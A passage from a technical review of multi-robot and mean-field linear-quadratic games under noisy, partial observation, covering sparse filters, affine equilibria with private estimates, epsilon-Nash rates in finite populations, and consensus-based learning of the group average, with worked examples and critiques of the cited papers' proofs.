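| $10v$ | 10 | 1 | 0.91 | 0.09 |

In the chain, filtering the reading works better than ignoring it. When a single reading is very noisy, the two are almost equally good, because the filter gives that reading very little weight.

A penalty can also act as a crude filter, because it shrinks a gain before removing it. If player 3 applies a fraction $k$ of the full gain to a raw reading, its average loss is $[(1-k)^2v+k^2s]/64$. The best $k$ is $v/(v+s)$, the same factor the filter uses, so some reduction helps whenever $s$ is positive. Liu and colleagues observed the same pattern in the formation, where some positive penalty did better than none at every noise level above zero.

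This does not always hold, because players can affect each other's costs. Suppose two players on a line try to meet. Player $i$'s cost is half the squared final distance between them plus half the square of its own move. Their starting positions are independent, with mean zero and variance $v$. Each knows its own position and measures the other's with an error of variance $s$. With full information, each would move a third of the way towards the other.

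The table gives each player's expected cost for $v=1$, using the penalty that gives the lowest cost. The last column is for the equilibrium in which players allow for the errors in both estimates.

| Noise variance $s$ | Full gains, raw readings | Full gains, filtered readings | Best penalty, raw readings | Equilibrium with private readings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.239 | 0.247 | 0.239 | 0.243 |
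| 1 | 0.389 | 0.361 | 0.297 | 0.316 |
| 10 | 1.889 | 0.475 | 0.334 | 0.366 |

A filter alone captures 30 per cent of the penalty's benefit when $s=1$ and 91 per cent when $s=10$. The rest comes from the bias in the players' own gains. Each player moves further from its own position towards zero, which helps the other, and neither needs to rely as much on its readings. However, the penalised strategies are not an equilibrium. At $s=1$, a player could deviate and reduce its cost by about 1 per cent. When $s$ is below $\frac1{15}$, every positive penalty makes both players worse off.

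The formation combines both situations, since robots 2 and 3 follow robot 1 and also depend on each other. Robot 1's path has no random disturbance, so a robot that combined its readings over time could soon locate it accurately. This suggests that a filter would capture much of the 77 per cent, at least at high noise levels, but the experiment has no filtered baseline to measure how much. It shows that sparse gains are better than full gains applied to raw readings, but doesn't test full gains applied to good estimates.

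### Choosing which measurements to use

A robot that filters its readings can also reduce its sensing by leaving some measurements out of the filter. *Linear-Quadratic Gaussian Games with Distributed Sparse Estimation* (Qiu, Fotiadis and colleagues, 2026) applies the group lasso to the filter instead of the strategy. Each robot always applies the full-information equilibrium gains to its own estimate of everyone's state. The robots exchange no readings, estimates or controls during the game.

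Let $\Sigma$ be the covariance of robot $i$'s error before it takes a new reading, $V$ the covariance of the measurement noise and $C$ its observation matrix. A filter that used every measurement would choose its gain $K$ so that $K(C\Sigma C^\top+V)=\Sigma C^\top$. The sparse filter minimises

$$\big\|K(C\Sigma C^\top+V)-\Sigma C^\top\big\|_F^2+\sum_{j}\lambda_j\|K_j\|_F ,$$

where the block $K_j$ multiplies the measurement of robot $j$. If the resulting block is at least a fraction $r$ of its size in the full filter, the method restores it to its full value. Otherwise it sets the block to zero. The penalty therefore decides only whether the robot takes a measurement.

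The case where each robot's state is a single number and the errors about different robots are independent shows how this works. Robot $i$ then measures robot $j$ exactly when

$$\lambda_j\le2(1-r)\,\sigma_j(\sigma_j+V),$$

where $\sigma_j$ is the variance of its error about robot $j$. While robot $i$ skips measurements, this error may grow until the condition holds and a measurement reduces it again. With $r=0.2$, $V=1$ and $\lambda_j=10$, robot $i$ measures robot $j$ once $\sigma_j$ exceeds about 2.05. A follower in a long chain game would never measure player 1 at that penalty if player 1's disturbances had variance 1, because its error variance would not exceed 1.17.

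For the general case where $C$ is the identity, Qiu and colleagues prove that a robot restores all $m$ of its measurement blocks if its largest penalty is at most

$$\frac{2(1-r)}{\sqrt{m}}\cdot\frac{\sigma_{\min}(\Sigma)\,\big[\sigma_{\min}(\Sigma)+\sigma_{\min}(V)\big]^2}{\sigma_{\max}(\Sigma)+\sigma_{\max}(V)} ,$$

where $\sigma_{\min}$ and $\sigma_{\max}$ are the smallest and largest singular values. They conclude that the condition becomes easier to meet as the error grows, which keeps the error from growing too far.

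That holds if the error grows in every direction together. But if a robot keeps measuring itself and loses track of one other robot, only $\sigma_{\max}(\Sigma)$ grows, and the limit on the penalty falls. For example, if $V$ is the identity and $\sigma_{\min}(\Sigma)$ stays at 1 while $\sigma_{\max}(\Sigma)$ grows from 1 to 9, the limit falls to a fifth of its value. The method may still restore the missing measurement, as it does with independent errors, but the theorem does not guarantee it.

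Restoring blocks to their full-filter values is also not always best, because those values assume that the filter uses every measurement. Suppose a robot has two readings of a quantity with variance 1, each with an error variance of 1. The full filter gives each reading a weight of ⅓. If the robot drops one reading and keeps the other's weight at ⅓, the error variance of its estimate is 0.56, compared with 0.50 if it raises the weight to ½.

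The penalties can also reflect what each robot needs for control. Qiu and colleagues set $\lambda_j$ inversely proportional to the size of robot $i$'s feedback gain on robot $j$'s state, so a robot is more likely to measure the robots it responds to strongly. In their three-robot formation, robot 1 mostly measured itself, while robots 2 and 3 measured robot 1 more often than each other.

### Strategies that allow for private estimates

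Full-information gains are not generally an equilibrium when each player has its own estimate of the state. In the two-player meeting game with $s=1$, each player filters its reading and expects the other to do the same. The other player, whose estimate is also imperfect, will do less than a fully informed player would, so the best response is to rely on it less. Allowing for this reduces each player's cost from 0.361 to 0.316 (12 per cent). With $s=10$, the reduction is 23 per cent.

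Qiu and colleagues later extended their method to make this adjustment for any number of robots. Each robot's strategy is affine in its estimate $\hat x_i$ of the joint state:

$$u_i=-\Gamma_i\hat x_i-\alpha_i .$$

To update its estimate, a robot has to predict the others' controls. It uses the self-projecting belief described earlier, treating the others' estimates as the same as its own. The prediction is usually wrong, so every robot's actions affect the others' errors.

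The calculation therefore treats the true state and all the robots' errors as one larger state $z$. With three robots and four state variables each, $z$ has 48 entries. For given strategies and filters, each robot's expected cost-to-go is an exact quadratic function of $z$. Setting the derivatives of each robot's cost-to-go with respect to its own $\Gamma_i$ and $\alpha_i$ to zero gives linear equations for all the robots' gains at each step.

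The coefficients of these equations depend on the mean and second moment of $z$, and so on the strategies at earlier steps. A single gain has to serve all the states a robot cannot tell apart, as with the restricted strategies discussed earlier. The algorithm alternates between forward and backward calculations:

1. Start with the full-information gains, and with the filters that give the smallest error variance for those gains.
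2. Hold the filters fixed. Compute the mean and second moment of $z$ forwards, then solve for the gains backwards. Repeat both until the gains settle.
3. Hold the new gains fixed and recompute each robot's filter forwards.
4. Return to step 2 until the gains and filters stop changing.

With one robot, the equations give the standard LQG solution. Without noise, they give the coupled Riccati equations. For games that are not linear-quadratic, the algorithm repeatedly approximates the game around a simulated path.

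### What the conditions guarantee

Any local equilibrium in affine strategies must satisfy the first-order equations. Conversely, suppose the gains solve the equations for the moments they produce, and each robot's cost has positive curvature in its own gains and constants at every step. Qiu and colleagues conclude that, with the filter gains held fixed, the strategies are then a local feedback Nash equilibrium in the affine class, so no robot can benefit from a small change to its affine strategy at a single step.

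The paper's definition of equilibrium requires the condition to hold whatever strategies the robots used earlier, but the proof checks only the moments that result if every robot has followed the candidate strategies. Different earlier strategies would generally require different gains.

The derivation also treats a deviation as known to the other robots. When robot $i$ changes its gain, the equations change every other robot's prediction of robot $i$'s control. The definition of a Nash equilibrium says that the other robots' strategies, including the predictions inside their filters, should stay the same when robot $i$ deviates.

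For example, let the state start at 1, with player 1 changing it by $u$ and player 2 then changing it by $v$. Each player's cost is the square of the final state plus the square of its own move. Player 2 has no sensor, so it offsets half of the state it predicts. If player 2's prediction adjusts to every change in player 1's strategy, player 1 expects $v=-\frac12(1+u)$ and chooses $u=-0.2$, at a cost of 0.20. But if player 1 moves by $-0.3$ without player 2 knowing, player 2's move stays the same and player 1's cost falls to 0.18, so $u=-0.2$ is not an equilibrium choice. In the Nash equilibrium, both players move by $-\frac13$.

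If player 2 could see the new state exactly, $u=-0.2$ would be correct, because player 2 would react to it. The error therefore matters most when robots rely more on predictions than on measurements. Because of this error, the conditions also do not rule out that a robot could gain by misleading another robot's filter, as in the earlier signalling examples.

There is no proof that a solution satisfying this definition exists, or that the alternating algorithm converges. The algorithm stops early if an update would increase the error in the equations, so the final gains may satisfy them only approximately. The filters minimise the variance of each robot's estimation error, which may not minimise its cost. The definition also considers only deviations to affine strategies, although Witsenhausen's counterexample shows that nonlinear strategies can outperform affine ones.

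### Results with dense and sparse measurements

Qiu and colleagues tested the method on planar formation, navigation, a formation of three drones, and two robot arms turning a rod together. The baseline uses the full-information gains with the best filters for those gains. This is a fairer comparison than applying the gains to raw readings, because both methods use filters.

The new method had a lower mean cost than the baseline in every task at every noise level tested, by up to 40.0 per cent. Tracking errors and minimum distances between robots improved by up to 52.7 per cent. In most tasks the advantage grew with the noise, as in the two-player meeting game. The errors in the first-order equations were also orders of magnitude smaller.

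As Qiu and colleagues note, a lower mean cost does not show that the strategies are closer to an equilibrium. It also does not show that every robot benefits. The errors in the equations are better evidence, but they measure the slope of a robot's cost, not how much the robot could lower that cost by deviating.

The method was also tested on two wheeled robots that had to avoid each other. Each robot's cost fell from 1.239 to 0.409, and the smallest distance between them rose from 0.29 to 0.89 metres. A motion-capture system measured the robots' positions, and a laptop added separate noise for each robot to simulate sensor errors.

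To reduce the number of measurements, the method first computes the strategies with all measurements available. It then holds those strategies fixed and applies the sparse filter, which puts a lower penalty on a robot's measurements of the robots it responds to strongly. In the best trade-off reported, the robots used 79.2 per cent fewer measurement blocks and their mean cost rose by 4.2 per cent.

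The table gives results for several tasks, and costs are comparable only within a task. A fixed penalty is the same for all measurements, while an adaptive penalty depends on the feedback gains.

| Task | Penalty | Measurement blocks used | Mean cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Planar formation, linear dynamics | None | 100% | 2.129 |
| | Adaptive | 64.0% | 2.185 |
| Planar formation, nonlinear dynamics | Fixed | 82.9% | 5.068 |
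| | Adaptive | 38.9% | 5.206 |
| Navigation, linear dynamics | Fixed | 18.6% | 0.657 |
| | Adaptive | 18.6% | 0.592 |
| Two robot arms | Fixed | 34.9% | 4.585 |
| | Adaptive | 31.2% | 2.032 |
| Drone formation | Low fixed | 69.0% | 0.099 |
| | High fixed | 18.5% | 0.248 |

The navigation results show that the choice of measurements matters as well as their number. Both penalties use 18.6 per cent of the blocks, but the adaptive one gives a 10 per cent lower cost. Its estimation errors are not always smaller, but they matter less because the robots measure what affects their actions most.

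The costs in the table are calculated from the model, or from its LQ approximation for nonlinear tasks, rather than from simulated runs. The strategies are still those computed for full measurement. If a robot knows that the others have stopped measuring it, its best gains will generally be different, and recomputing them would change which measurements are worth taking. Qiu and colleagues do not alternate between the two calculations because doing so could be numerically unstable. The strategies and sparse filters together are therefore not an equilibrium, and the 4.2 per cent rise in the robots' mean cost does not bound how much one robot could save by deviating.

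## Large populations in which each player uses its own state

A sparse strategy lets a player ignore the states of some other players. In a large group, a player whose cost depends on the others only through a group average may be able to ignore all their states, because it can predict the average without observing anyone. Mean-field games build on this idea.

### The average as a path that nobody can move

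Suppose $N$ players on a line each move twice, with $x_i(t+1)=x_i(t)+u_i(t)$ for $t=1,2$. Let $\bar x(t)$ be the average position of all the players, and let player $i$'s cost be

$$J_i=\frac12\sum_{t=1}^{2}\Big[\big(x_i(t+1)-\tfrac12\bar x(t+1)\big)^2+u_i(t)^2\Big].$$

Each player therefore wants to be at half the average position. *Can mean field game equilibria amongst exchangeable agents survive under partial observability* (Rajabali and Malhamé, 2023) uses costs of this form. When players aim for a multiple of the average below 1, the costs can describe mobile phones in the same cell, which raise their power to overcome noise from one another. A multiple of 1 describes fish that follow their school.

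The starting positions are independent, with mean 11 and variance $v$. If one player moves by one unit, the average moves by $1/N$. The players' random differences also largely cancel, so the average starting position has variance $v/N$. As $N$ grows, the average approaches a path $m(1), m(2), m(3)$ that each player can predict but not change.

Against a fixed path, each player has an ordinary control problem. Solving it backwards gives

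$$u_i(1)=-0.6x_i(1)+0.2m(2)+0.1m(3),\qquad u_i(2)=-\tfrac12x_i(2)+\tfrac14m(3).$$

The path must also be the one that these strategies produce. Averaging the players' new positions gives the consistency conditions

$$m(2)=0.4m(1)+0.2m(2)+0.1m(3),\qquad m(3)=\tfrac12m(2)+\tfrac14m(3).$$

With $m(1)=11$, the solution is $m(2)=6$ and $m(3)=4$. One can also find it by guessing a path for the average, computing the players' best responses and using the average they produce as the next guess. The table starts from the guess that the average stays at 11.

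| Round | Average after the first move | Average after the second move |
|---|---|---|
| Guess | 11 | 11 |
| 1 | 7.70 | 6.60 |
| 2 | 6.60 | 4.95 |
| 3 | 6.22 | 4.35 |
| Fixed point | 6 | 4 |

At the fixed point, the strategies are

$$u_i(1)=-0.6x_i(1)+1.6,\qquad u_i(2)=-\tfrac12x_i(2)+1 .$$

A player who starts at 21 moves to 10 and then to 6, while one who starts at 1 moves to 2 and stays there, and neither needs to observe the other players. A strategy and a path form a mean-field equilibrium if the strategy is optimal against the path and the path is the average that results when everyone uses the strategy.

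A consistent path does not always exist. If the players in this game aimed for about 1.38 times the average, the consistency conditions would have no solution. Rajabali and Malhamé warn that with multiples above 1, a solution may exist only for short games.

Noisy readings of a player's own position add little difficulty in this simple game. The player can filter them and use the resulting estimate in place of $x_i$, as a single controller would. Its problem doesn't involve any other player's estimate, so the regress of beliefs about beliefs doesn't arise.

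### What a player could still save in a finite group

In a finite group, the average is neither perfectly predictable nor completely beyond a player's influence. The usual proof that the strategies are still an epsilon-Nash equilibrium compares the finite game with the limit:

1. If everyone uses the mean-field strategy, the mean squared difference between $\bar x(t)$ and $m(t)$ is of order $1/N$.
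2. The typical difference is therefore of order $1/\sqrt N$, and so is the resulting change in a player's cost.
3. If one player deviates, it moves the average by only about $1/N$ times the size of its deviation. Its cost is again within order $1/\sqrt N$ of what the same deviation would cost in the limit.
4. In the limit no deviation lowers the player's cost, so in the finite game it can save at most an amount of order $1/\sqrt N$.

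*Indefinite Linear-Quadratic Partially Observed Mean-Field Game* proves this rate for players who have noisy observations of their own states, even when a player who deviates can use everyone's observations.

The $1/\sqrt N$ rate is an upper bound, and a player's actual saving from deviating may shrink faster. Huang and Yang (2021), in *Linear Quadratic Mean Field Games*, obtain order $1/N$ for a class of LQ games in which players observe their own states exactly. They explain that the $1/\sqrt N$ rate typically comes from bounding the difference in costs with the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality. They instead compute a deviator's best response and its cost directly. They knew of only one similar earlier result, for a game with finitely many states.

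The two-move game shows why the faster rate is plausible. The mean-field strategy is already optimal against the predicted path, so a small error in the prediction has no first-order effect on what a player could save. The saving depends on the square of the error, which is of order $1/N$ on average. For large $N$, a deviator who sees everyone's position saves about

$$\frac{0.015\,v}{N}+\frac{1.05+0.06\,v}{N^2}.$$

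The term in $1/N$ comes from seeing how far the others' average is from its expected value. The term in $1/N^2$ comes from accounting for the player's own weight in the average, which requires no information about the others. The table gives exact savings for $v=100$, when each player's expected cost is about 50.

| Number of players | Saving by a deviator who sees only its own state | Saving by a deviator who sees everyone |
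|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2.0 | 2.3 |
| 10 | 0.072 | 0.20 |
| 100 | 0.0007 | 0.016 |
| 1,000 | 0.000007 | 0.0015 |

With two players, most of the saving comes from the player's own influence on the average, but with 100 players, almost all of it comes from seeing the other players' states.

Even with two players, the informed deviator lowers its cost by only about 5 per cent here, because the players affect one another weakly. The general theorems do not guarantee such a small gain in small groups, since their rates contain unspecified constants. The proof in *Indefinite Linear-Quadratic Partially Observed Mean-Field Game* also requires the population to exceed a size that depends on such constants. The designer of a three-robot formation therefore cannot determine $\varepsilon$ from a rate of $1/\sqrt N$ or $1/N$ alone.

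### Starting from the finite game

The calculation above starts with an infinite population and then tests the result in a finite one. The direct approach instead solves the $N$-player game with full information and then lets $N$ grow. *Linear Quadratic Mean Field Games* (2018), an earlier paper with the same main title as Huang and Yang's, derives a decentralised strategy this way. Liang and colleagues use the same approach to compare open-loop and feedback equilibria.

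In the last step of the two-move game, the full-information feedback strategies have the following gains.

| Number of players | Gain on own state | Gain on each other player's state | Sum of the gains on all other players |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | −0.351 | 0.0779 | 0.078 |
| 10 | −0.471 | 0.0165 | 0.149 |
| 100 | −0.497 | 0.0017 | 0.165 |
| Limit | −0.500 | 0 | 0.167 |

As $N$ grows, each gain on another player's state goes to zero, but the sum of these gains does not. Taking the limit of each gain separately would therefore lose the response to the group. Liang and colleagues keep this response by multiplying the gains on the other players' states by $N$ before taking the limit. In the limit, the last move is $-\frac12x_i(2)+\frac16\bar x(2)$. Replacing $\bar x(2)$ with its predicted value of 6 gives the strategy found earlier, $-\frac12x_i(2)+1$.

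In their continuous-time model, the average can also enter each player's dynamics, which are $\dot x_i=Ax_i+G\bar x+Bu_i$ plus independent noise. The limiting strategy and path are

$$u_i=K_1x_i+K_2m+k,\qquad \dot m=(A+G+BK_1+BK_2)\,m+Bk .$$

The players can compute $K_1$, $K_2$, $k$ and $m$ in advance, although all four may change over time.

Liang and colleagues find that the open-loop and feedback equilibria differ in the finite game, but both lead to this limit. When one player deviates in a large group, each other player who sees it reacts by an amount of order $1/N$. Together these reactions change the average by order $1/N$, so the deviating player gains almost nothing by trying to influence the others.

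The direct approach also gives sharper existence conditions than solving the consistency condition in the infinite game, which usually yields only sufficient conditions. Liang and colleagues show that the Riccati equations of the $N$-player game have solutions for all sufficiently large $N$ if and only if two limiting Riccati equations do. For the open-loop game, they also assume that each player's problem is convex. One of the limiting equations is the ordinary single-controller equation, and the other determines the response to the average.

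They prove that the rescaled gains differ from their limits by order $1/N$, and that the mean squared error in the average is of the same order. Their definition of an asymptotic equilibrium also requires a deviator's saving to be of order $1/N$. As shown earlier, gains that are close to their limits do not guarantee this on their own, so Huang and Yang's direct calculation of the saving is the stronger evidence for that rate.

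### When the average is not predictable

The players need not be identical. Suppose the average position before the last step is 6, half the players aim for half the next average, and the other half aim for the next average itself. If both types start with an average of 6, the first type will average 4.2 after the step and the second 5.4, so the next overall average is 4.8. Each player needs to know its own state, its own type and the number 4.8, but someone must know the proportions and costs of the types to compute that number.

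The number of players contributing to each average matters more. Suppose each player in the two-move game aims for half the average position of $k$ neighbours. The same strategies still form an equilibrium when a deviating player sees only its own state, but a player who could also see its neighbours' states would save $0.015v/k$. With two neighbours and $v=100$ this is 0.75, whatever the size of the whole group. Başar therefore assumes that each neighbourhood has a very large number of players.

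A single influential player causes a similar problem. Suppose it accounts for half of a weighted average before the last step, moves halfway to zero, and has a position that differs by $e$ from what the others expected. A small player that could see this position would save $e^2/256$, however many small players there are.

If the small players do see the influential one, they all react to it, so it can change the path of the average. Başar describes a version in which this player is a leader who announces its strategy in advance. For each possible strategy, the followers play a mean-field game, and the leader chooses the strategy that minimizes its cost. As the number of followers grows, the approximation errors for the leader and the followers go to zero. Huang and Yang cite work on major players, including a model in which players have partial information and must use filters.

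The players' random disturbances must also be independent, or they will not cancel in the average. Suppose a gust pushes every player in the two-move game by $w$ just before the last move. If all players keep using the precomputed value of 6, the average ends at $4+\frac12w$ instead of 4. A player who could see the average would save $w^2/64$, and a larger population would not reduce this saving.

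A public signal can solve this problem. If everyone observes a gust of 3, the average before the last move is 9 instead of 6, and the players can compute a new strategy, $-\frac12x_i(2)+1.5$. They can know in advance how to update the average, though not what it will be.

*Indefinite Linear-Quadratic Partially Observed Mean-Field Game* uses such a signal. In its example, investors hold stock through companies whose finances they observe imperfectly, while everyone sees information about the stock price. Each investor wants a high final balance that stays close to the group average. The mean-field strategy reduces an investor's stock holding as its estimated balance rises further above the average. In a simulation with 5,000 investors, the actual average stays close to the path computed from the public signal. The simulation does not test how much an investor could gain by deviating from this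 strategy.

Common noise can also have the advantage of making the equilibrium unique. Huang and Yang cite a result by Tchuendom in which an LQ mean-field game has several equilibria without common noise and only one with it.

Finally, the players need to know the mean starting position. Suppose that in a very large group they all believe it is 11, but it is actually $11+E$. A player who knew the true value could reduce its cost by $0.015E^2$. The law of large numbers doesn't help, because it makes the average predictable only for someone who knows the distribution of starting positions.

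### Learning the average from a few neighbours

Rajabali and Malhamé study players who do not know this distribution. Each player's cost depends on the average of the whole group, but the player can exchange information only with its neighbours on a fixed, connected graph that looks the same from every player's position.

Each player first takes its own starting position as its estimate $z_i$ of the initial average. It then keeps adjusting this estimate towards those of its neighbours:

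$$\dot z_i=r\sum_{j\text{ next to }i}(z_j-z_i).$$

Here $r$ is the speed of communication relative to the speed at which the players move. At regular intervals, each player uses the mean-field equations to forecast the current average from its latest $z_i$, and puts the forecast into the full-information strategy. The exchange improves the players' knowledge of where the group started, but gives them no information about later disturbances to the average.

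The differences between the players' estimates shrink at least as fast as $e^{-r\lambda_2t}$, where $\lambda_2$ is the second-smallest eigenvalue of the graph's Laplacian matrix. Information spreads faster when $\lambda_2$ is larger. The forecast error also depends on how the average grows or shrinks.

If the players aim for a multiple of the average, and that multiple is below 1, the average is stable and the expected error of every forecast goes to zero over a long enough horizon. The expected error would go to zero even if the players never communicated, because the average itself goes to zero. Communication makes the error vanish faster and makes it small relative to the average.

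If the players aim for the average itself, the average grows like $e^{at}$, where $a$ is the growth rate of a player's state without control. The expected error then goes to zero if and only if

$$r>\frac{a}{\lambda_2}.$$

When $a$ is positive, the required speed can be very high. On a cycle, where each player has two neighbours, $\lambda_2=4\sin^2(\pi/N)$, so the required speed grows like $N^2$. For $a=1$, it is about 2.6 with 10 players, 253 with 100 and 25,330 with 1,000. If every player could communicate with every other, $\lambda_2$ would equal $N$ and the required speed would fall as the group grew.

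Rajabali and Malhamé also compute the variance of the error. The part due to disturbances is proportional to $1/N$, while the part due to incomplete communication shrinks as estimates spread among the players. In their numerical example, where players aim for 0.6 times the average, larger groups reach a lower variance but take longer.

These results cover the accuracy of the forecasts but not how much a player could reduce its cost by deviating. Rajabali and Malhamé treat a sufficiently accurate forecast as a sign that the mean-field equilibrium can emerge and leave the effect on costs to future work. A player could incur considerable extra cost before the forecasts become accurate, especially in a short game.

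They also assume that the players share information honestly, as users of navigation apps do when they benefit from one another's data. The exchange preserves the sum of the estimates, so a player who misreports its starting position by $D$ eventually shifts everyone's estimate by $D/N$. In a group of 100, misreporting by 100 units shifts the estimate by one unit. Because the model does not penalize exaggeration, each player's small weight does not by itself prevent manipulation.

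### Başar's case for the approach and its limits

Başar presents mean-field games as "the Answer" to the difficulty of finding even approximate equilibria when players have different information. A player in the infinite population doesn't have to work out what any other individual knows, because no single individual affects the average. Players can solve this simpler game and use its strategies in the finite one, with an error that goes to zero as the population grows. Adding players also doesn't make each player's calculation larger.

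Başar also recommends the approach for the games mentioned earlier in which the next state depends on the previous two states, because strategies that use the full history are impractical over an infinite horizon or with many players.

But this approach requires a suitable infinite-population version of the game, possibly with several populations. A crowd of similar vehicles may have such a version, but there is no obvious one for the three-robot formation because each robot has its own place in the triangle.

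Computing the average also requires full knowledge of the model. Başar suggests that a central coordinator could collect the players' states or strategies, compute the average and broadcast it, then repeat this as the players update their strategies. With several populations, it would compute one average for each. The players would then need much less information about one another, but the coordinator would need information from all of them during the computation.

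For players who do not know even their own dynamics or costs, Başar proposes reinforcement learning, in which they improve their strategies by trial and error. Without an explicit formula for their costs, players can only estimate how a change in strategy would affect those costs. Başar says that guarantees for learning from a finite amount of data need further study. Başar also cites a learning method that may make the central coordinator unnecessary.
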